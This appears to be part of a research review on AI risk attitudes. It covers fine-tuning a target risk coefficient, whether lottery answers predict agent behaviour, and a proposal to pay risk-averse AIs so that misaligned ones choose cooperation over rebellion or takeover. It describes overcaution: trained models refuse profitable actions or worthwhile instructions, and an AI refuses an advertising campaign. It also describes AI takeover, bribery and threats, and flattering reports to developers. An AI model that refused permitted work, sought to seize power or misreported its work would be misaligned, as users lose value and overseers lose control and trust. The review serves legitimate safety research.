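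### Training in a chosen attitude

A prompt works only while it stays in the model's context, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the new attitude is there from the start of every conversation. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose β had been 0.0091 with their main wording, aiming for a β of 0.0045 in one version and a nearly risk-neutral 0.0001 in another.

For every training pair, they calculated the gap between the scores that a chooser with the target β would give the two options, and trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its own gap and that one. For example, with a target β of 0.0001 and a κ of 1, the portfolio with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation should score 5.9 higher than the one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation.

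On new pairs of portfolios, the two versions had a β of 0.00456 and 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both lie well outside the intervals implied by their own standard errors. Still, the misses are too small to matter much in practice. The first would cost the principal about 0.02% of the gain from a risky investment and the second about 2%, according to the earlier formula for a delegate that misjudges its principal's coefficient, which assumes a slightly different utility function.

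The training also made the model's choices much less random. The original Llama chose between those two portfolios almost at random. The version with the higher target would take the riskier portfolio 79% of the time, and the nearly risk-neutral version would take it more than 99% of the time.

The model could reach its target β without being coherent. In an earlier attempt, Buchanan and Foster trained it mainly to match the gaps. The nearly risk-neutral version reached its target, but adding a useless third portfolio changed its preferences badly, and it scored 0.36 on their index. The score rose to 0.95 after they added penalties for favouring a position and for changing the odds when a worse option appeared.

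Each of the final versions took less than three hours to train, so a developer could make one for each of the five classes of user that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose, instead of relying on a prompt that may not have the right effect. (Some researchers want to train AI systems to be risk-averse for safety, whatever their users prefer.) But the new pairs were still portfolio choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on portfolios would change how a travel assistant books connections for a user who wants it to be risk-tolerant.

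### Do answers about lotteries predict conduct?

Most of these tests are quick questions about imaginary money, while a delegate may work for hours with real money. Buchanan and Foster checked one part of this difference by letting four small models explain their reasoning before they answered. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two:

| Model | β when answering at once | β after reasoning |
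|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

The effect of position grew in all four models when they reasoned before answering. When Llama 3.1 8B answered at once, coming first on the list had about the same effect as 4.5 extra points of return, compared with about 14 points when it reasoned first. A coefficient measured from instant answers is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do after reasoning, as the experiment with gold and silver coins by Jarne Ornia and colleagues also suggests. Models that developers have trained to reason at length may be less affected by position.

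The imaginary stakes raise a different problem for models than for people. Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when they could win real cash, presumably because they wanted it. A language model keeps no money in either case, but real stakes could change whether it treats the principal's loss as real. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by ten and a hundred and found that the models kept roughly the same ranking, but the larger stakes were still imaginary. A better comparison would give an agent control of a small real account and then present the same decisions as an exercise.

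Models' training data may also have included descriptions of the tests. Ouyang and colleagues used well-known experiments from 1997 and 2008, with much the same wording and payoffs as in the economics literature. A model could therefore repeat what human subjects typically chose, or what a textbook calls rational. Buchanan and Foster drew their pairs from a pool of more than 13,000, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a model could still have learned how people are supposed to talk about risk and return, and could repeat that without applying it when managing a project.

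Some evidence suggests that answers carry over from one test to another. Ouyang and colleagues found that models that described themselves as risk-loving generally took more risk in the tasks than those that described themselves as risk-averse. Sun and colleagues' rankings also held across medicine and finance. But Liu and colleagues found that models made reasonable choices for different kinds of people in simple settings and did worse in more complex ones. Grok 4 also changed from the most cautious model to the boldest in the drone task, which took up to 100 steps and was the closest of the three to agentic work.

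Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a more direct reason for doubt. Buchanan and Foster found it moderately risk-averse. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the same model went from almost always careful to mostly careless after reading a note that the user didn't want to be asked. No single coefficient could have predicted both kinds of behaviour. In a long task, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether it notices that a step is risky and whether it thinks it has permission. A lottery question leaves neither in doubt, because it states the odds and asks for a choice.

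The two fine-tuned versions of Llama would allow a cleaner test of whether lottery choices help predict an agent's behavior. They started as the same model and differ mainly in their β, so a researcher could give both the same long tasks and count how often each deletes a file, spends money or makes a commitment for its user without checking. If the version with the higher β did so less often, lottery choices would have some predictive value, but if the two acted alike, a principal would learn more by watching her agent work.

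## Should an AI be risk-averse about its own resources?

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources. Each extra unit of money or computing power under an AI's control would be worth less to it than the last. Thornley and MacAskill see this as insurance in case an AI turns out *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend and might try to seize power to achieve them.

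A misaligned AI has little to lose by rebelling if its developers will shut it down or retrain it anyway. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying AIs for their work and, after some vetting, letting them spend the money as they like.

### The price of cooperation

How much an AI would need to be paid to cooperate rather than rebel depends heavily on its attitude to risk. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance its developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. A risk-neutral AI would cooperate only if x were more than about 98% of everything (0.5/0.51). Even if it were certain of being paid, it would want more than half.

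Now give the AI constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. This never exceeds 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5, however much there is to win. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The two are equal when x = 100 ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

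More generally, if the AI puts the chance of a successful rebellion at p and the chance of payment at q, the necessary payment is

x = (1/α) ln[q/(q − p)]

Raising q to 90% reduces the price to $81, and lowering it to 50.1% raises the price only to $622. But if q is no higher than p, no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts that very powerful AIs may be too confident of success to buy off, and hopes that developers can first pay less powerful AIs to help align the very powerful ones.

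Too much risk aversion creates a different danger, because the AI may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger, less likely gain from cooperating. Suppose the AI could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With an α of 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI cooperates. With an α of 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so the AI steals. It starts to prefer stealing at an α of about 0.07.

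Developers could aim for much less risk aversion. With an α of 0.000001, an AI would be nearly risk-neutral about a $1,000 gamble but would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues this could be affordable for a very capable AI.

Constant absolute risk aversion fits most people badly, but it has advantages for an AI. The AI wouldn't take bigger risks as it grew richer. Trainers could also check its choices without knowing how much it thinks it owns, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

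### Cautious with its own money, bold with yours

Forethought argues that an AI that is risk-averse about its own resources could still take whatever risks its principal wanted with her money. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their pay gives them reason to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money.

An ordinary share of the profits may not be enough to make a risk-averse AI choose as its principal would want. Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 must choose for a risk-neutral principal between a sure $450 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. With a 5% share, the sure option pays the AI $22.50, which has a utility of 0.201. The gamble pays it $50 or nothing, for an expected utility of 0.197, so it takes the sure $450 and costs the principal $50 on average.

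The principal can correct this with a curved fee that makes the AI's utility rise in a straight line with her payoff, z. For example, setting 1 − e^(−0.01y) equal to z/2000 and solving for the fee, y, gives

y = −100 ln(1 − z/2000)

The AI now gets $25.49 if it takes the sure option, and either $69.31 or nothing if it gambles. The sure option has an expected utility of 0.225 and the gamble has 0.25, so the AI gambles, as its principal would. This arrangement is an example of the sharing rules that Wilson and Ross studied. It works only if she can measure the payoff and the AI wants the fee.

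A well-meaning AI that isn't moved by pay wouldn't need the fee. If it aims to follow its principal's instructions, it can use her risk attitude because she wants it to, whatever it would do with its own money.

Risk aversion about resources is harder to separate from risk aversion about outcomes when an AI aims directly at good outcomes. Suppose an AI cares only about human welfare, and each dollar it controls buys the same amount of welfare. If it is consistently risk-averse about those dollars, it must also be risk-averse about welfare. A tiny chance of disaster might then lead it to refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good. Forethought advises against combining training for risk aversion about resources with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints, and thinks such training fits better with AIs that follow instructions within limits.

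If the training did spread to a principal's money, it could do a lot of damage. With an α of 0.01, losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. An assistant that applied this attitude to its user's savings would turn down an almost certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000.

An AI that has separate attitudes to risk for its own money and its principal's might still misjudge which money is its own. Suppose a company gives its assistant $5,000 for advertising. A campaign that costs the whole sum has a 90% chance of bringing in $20,000 and a 10% chance of bringing in nothing, so it gains $13,000 on average. If the assistant treats the budget as its own because it controls how the money is spent, it will refuse to run the campaign.

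### Does the caution spread to users' money?

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this separation, though that wasn't its main aim. The researchers wrote descriptions of an AI with an α of 0.01 per dollar. In one line, they wrote that the AI's caution applied to its own resources, and that it would follow a user who wanted expected value maximised. They put a description in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which never saw the description, to respond as the first would. The training used 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one.

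They compared this with training on worked answers to lottery questions. In the version called *tie-training*, 300 of the 1,000 questions had two or more equally good options. The table shows how often two of Google's Gemma models made the choice that fits an α of 0.01:

| Model | Training | With its own money | With a user's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 10% | 23% |
| | Best description | 86% | 57% |
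| | Tie-training | 59% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 14% | 21% |
| | Best description | 91% | 26% |
| | Tie-training | 89% | 81% |

Dhoot and colleagues treat a higher figure in the last column as a success because they want to know how widely the training generalises, but for a principal who hasn't asked for this caution, a rise is a failure. By the principal's standard, the described character worked very well in the larger model, which became cautious with its own money and hardly changed with a user's. All twelve versions of the description gave similar results for users' money, from 21% to 29%. Tie-training made the same model cautious with everyone's money.

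The smaller model did not separate the two nearly as well, although its descriptions contained the same line about users. Some of its change may be unrelated to risk, since training it to be the keeper of a small mineral museum raised the figure for users' money from 23% to 37%. Because every risk-averse description included the line about users, the experiment can't show how much difference that line made. The character training had only modest effects on two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so their results are a weak test of the separation.

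The training had side effects too. The larger Gemma model's share of correct answers fell from 82% to 62% on questions designed to catch excessive caution, and it was too cautious every time on gambles that were only just worth taking at an α of 0.01. All four models also became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which a user saving for retirement would not want her assistant to do with her pension.

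There is other evidence that training can make a model cautious in ways its developers did not intend. Ouyang and colleagues found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more risk-averse and affected their economic forecasts. A developer who wants an AI to be cautious only with its own money should therefore also test how it handles users' money.

### From small stakes to enormous ones

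Developers can train an AI on real gambles with a few dollars at stake, but they can't safely train it on real opportunities to seize power. The proposal therefore depends on caution learned at small stakes carrying over to enormous ones.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safer option in 2% of the largest gambles. Training on worked answers, with or without ties, raised this to about 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. When they adjusted the model's internal activations instead of retraining it, it chose the safer option in 39%. They found similar effects in four other models, but concluded that the caution doesn't yet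 generalise consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

The later results from Dhoot and colleagues are stronger in places. With the best description, Gemma-4-31B chose the safer option in 97% of the gambles with the largest stakes, up from 3%. After ordinary training on worked answers, the same model chose it in only 34% of those gambles, compared with 59% at medium stakes. Success in one model with one method is therefore little reason to expect it in another.

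Small-stakes tests can also make very different attitudes to risk look the same. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, without special training, gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid risk when that value was $10. An AI with an α of 0.01 would also give up 5% for an even chance of $20 or nothing. But when the expected value rose to $10 million, the two models gave up about 15%, whereas the AI with an α of 0.01 would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at $69.

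This also matters for ordinary delegation. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who lets a model invest a small sum before trusting it with the whole portfolio. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% at $10 million, so a trial with a small sum wouldn't have revealed that caution.

None of these experiments gave a model real money or a real chance to rebel. The benchmark labels the safer lottery "cooperation", but that label doesn't make the choice a good test of how a misaligned AI would behave if it saw a chance to escape human control.

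### Objections and replies

Forethought considers several objections to the plan. The payments could help fund a rebellion, and it might be better not to make AIs care about resources at all. Forethought replies that the sums are small and that almost any goal already gives an AI a reason to want resources. Training might also bring out an undesirable character, such as a timid or regretful one, and only experiments can show whether it would.

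If outsiders tried to bribe a risk-averse AI, it would care more about whether they would pay than about how much they offered. If it saw a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and a 50% chance of payment from an outsider, it would refuse even an offer of the whole universe. Threats seem more worrying, because the AI's utility function makes large losses terrible even though it makes large gains almost worthless. Critics of the proposal ask what the AI would do if an enemy threatened to destroy everything it valued. Thornley replies that giving in would probably not be the best way to avoid a catastrophe. That may be true, but it depends on whose threats the AI finds more credible.

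An AI that feared catastrophes might also disobey instructions that made one more likely. Forethought answers that paying the AI lets it offset the loss by spending the money on what it values. Suppose obeying raises the chance of catastrophe from r to s, and the AI expects to receive and spend its pay in a fraction q of those catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe it can't offset is then (1 − q)s if it obeys, and r if it refuses and gets nothing. It will obey, roughly, as long as s/r is less than 1/(1 − q). If q is 90%, it would tolerate up to a tenfold increase in the risk. An increase from one in a million to one in a thousand would require a q above 99.9%, so the AI might refuse some instructions that most people would think well worth the risk.

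A misaligned AI might also want to take over to make the future more predictable, though Forethought calculates that a slightly larger payment would outweigh this incentive. It might also reason itself out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. That preference is consistent with expected utility theory, though it looks foolish, and Samuelson's argument about repeated bets implies that facing many independent gambles gives a CARA agent no reason to abandon it. But a real AI would only approximate this utility function, so it might still abandon the preference.

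Some critics would prefer risk-neutral AIs that attempt a takeover early and fail, because a failed attempt would be more convincing evidence of danger than anything an AI revealed in a deal. But the takeover might succeed. Thornley suggests a safer test, in which people give an AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeys.

Another objection is that when work is hard to judge, as safety research is, an AI that wants its pay might tell its developers what they want to hear. Forethought proposes holding back part of the payment until people can evaluate the work. This gives a risk-averse AI a reason to do good work, provided it expects its developers to recognise it eventually and still pay for it. If evaluation takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633.

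The objection most relevant to delegation is that an AI running a large company must take risks to do its job, and training it to be cautious with its own money may also make it cautious with the company's. Thornley suggests that each training question instruct the AI to choose the option that the target utility function favours. A well-meaning AI could then choose cautiously to follow the instruction, without becoming more cautious itself. The benchmark's questions instead ask the model to choose whichever option it finds most attractive, so a well-meaning model trained on them may learn caution as its own preference.
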